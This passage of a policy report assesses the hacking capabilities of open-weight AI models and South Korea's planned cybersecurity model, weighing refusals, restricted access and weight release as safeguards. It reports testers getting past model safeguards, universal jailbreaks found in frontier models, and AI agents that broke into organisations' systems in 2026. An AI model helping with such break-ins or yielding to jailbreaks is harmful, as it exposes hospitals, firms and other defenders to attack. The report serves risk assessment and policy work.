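| Cyber Index | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57%, Kimi K3 41%, GLM-5.3 36% |
| BB Arena | 3 of 100 solved | Claude Opus 5 22, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 21, Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 |

The Cyber Index is a poor guide to which models could carry out an attack. Mistral said in October that Large 4 was among the top five models on it, but also explained that leading closed models scored near zero on one of the index's tests because they refused to do the task. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking by Epoch AI's measure, scores well below Large 4 on the index. BB Arena tests something closer to what an outside attacker does, though refusals could also partly explain a low score there.

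Large 4 seems useful for a bank checking its own code, but much weaker at breaking into somebody else's system. At breaking into systems, Mistral is probably further behind than the 4 to 7 months estimated for the best Chinese models, and nothing in these results suggests that Large 4 has reached the level of Mythos Preview.

Mistral limited access to the model only during the three weeks of outside testing before it published the weights. Anyone has been able to download and run the model since 29 October, as Deccan Chronicle's *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) reported. The security company Orange Cyberdefense planned further tests, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026). These could help customers use the model safely, but they come too late to affect the release decision.

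The remaining safeguard is the model's own refusals. In Mistral's comparison, its model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious requests, Kimi K3 refused 94 per cent and GLM-5.3 refused 87 per cent. But the American and British testers found that Kimi K3 helped them write exploits and carry out attacks without objecting, and Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time. A high refusal rate on these standard requests is evidently a poor guide to whether a model would help a determined attacker.

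### What South Korea has planned

The South Korean government wants its cybersecurity model ready by the end of 2026. Park reported that Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said in July that developers would make it by training existing sovereign models on security data.

On 3 September the South Korean government gave its cybersecurity AI model project to a group led by Naver Cloud, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). The science ministry had dropped Naver Cloud from its national contest eight months earlier. Naver committed 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won, as 장 (2026) reports in *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현*. That is slightly more than the 3,800 chips Mistral used to train Large 4.

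LG CNS, the LG group's technology services company, said a week later that it would develop a Korean security model comparable to Mythos. One of its managers said that export controls kept recurring and that South Korea couldn't leave its cyber defence to other countries (남, 2026, *"해외 의존엔 한계"…LG CNS, '미토스급' 한국형 보안 AI 개발할 것*).

Kim Seung-joo, a security professor at Korea University, told 박 (2026), in *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*, that the project had to decide whether its aim was to use a home-grown foundation model or to build a security model that could compete with the world's best. The choice also matters for safety. In August, models from the three established Korean teams scored little more than half as much as the leading model on a general index, so a security model built on one of them by December is unlikely to match Mythos. If the government wants to match Mythos, it will have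 to plan for the dangers that led Anthropic to restrict that model.

The model was still unfinished in September, so its ability is unknown. Because the government intends it for the public sector, South Korea can easily avoid an exposed period by restricting access. This is the quickest safeguard to copy, because a developer can do it on the day the model is ready. If Naver keeps the weights on guarded servers and lets only approved agencies use the model, s can equal g. The weights would still need strong protection from theft. If the group publishes the weights, as the teams in the national contest did, it can no longer restrict access.

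Naver's framework has no capability threshold for hacking, but the government could set one in its agreement with the company.

### The view that they are too far behind to matter

On this view, developers outside the hubs can adopt safety norms late because their models will gain dangerous abilities even later. The BB Arena results and the Korean scores support this view. So does Kimi K3's failure to achieve the most severe result in July, since even a leading Chinese developer was well short of the frontier on the most serious kind of exploit.

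Restricted access may help keep followers behind, because distillation can't copy hacking answers that the stronger model refuses to give. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness.

A criminal who wants an open-weight model for hacking can already download GLM-5.3, which is better at it than Large 4 appears to be, so Mistral's release probably added little to the danger. That doesn't excuse a weak release process, because Mistral's later models could catch up.

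### How quickly that could change

Kimi K3 was far behind in July, but Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 in AISI's later tests. This shows how soon a reassuring result can go out of date, although the tests were different and so don't measure how much Moonshot improved. AISI also estimated that the gap shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, which supports the view that developers outside the hubs will matter soon.

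These developers can build on another company's model instead of closing the gap by themselves. A company in Seoul or Bengaluru that builds on Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the model's hacking ability immediately. It would then trail the June frontier by the five months Moonshot took, plus the time its own changes take. Its safety team would have much less time to prepare than if the company had trained a model from scratch.

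Moonshot tried to add a safeguard in time by reducing the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Developers that build on the model benefit from the reduction without any effort. It is also a better safeguard for open weights than refusals, because users can't easily restore a missing ability. But the reduction evidently wasn't large, since AISI still found the model as capable as Mythos 5 on its new networks.

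Supporters of open weights reply that defenders gain as well. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, pointing out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

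The strongest evidence for this view would be a model from Mistral, Naver or another developer outside the hubs that performed nearly as well as the leading models on tests of offensive capabilities. So far the evidence comes from Chinese models that such developers could build on. This shows that the danger is near, but not that anyone outside the hubs has created it.

### Stronger models from the hubs

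Others think that focusing on late developers misses the larger danger. The leading laboratories reach each dangerous ability first, and other developers follow after a delay. If the gap stays at about five months, the danger from next year's open-weight models will depend mostly on how fast the leaders move this year. AISI's December finding fits this view well, because the gap barely changed while the models anyone could download became much more capable.

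Leading developers' own safeguards also fail. The Next Web reported that the safety group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 came from leading laboratories, so no rules at late-adopting developers could have stopped them.

Papadatos gives the main counterargument: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." GLM-5.2 refused nothing when SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking and on biology with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. A closed laboratory can also patch its model after someone finds a jailbreak.

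How much the hubs matter therefore depends on the danger. A slightly weaker model with no working safeguards is more useful to criminals than a stronger one that refuses to help them. But the most capable models are the bigger worry for accidents in which a model itself acts recklessly, and the break-ins of 2026 are evidence that such accidents have already begun.
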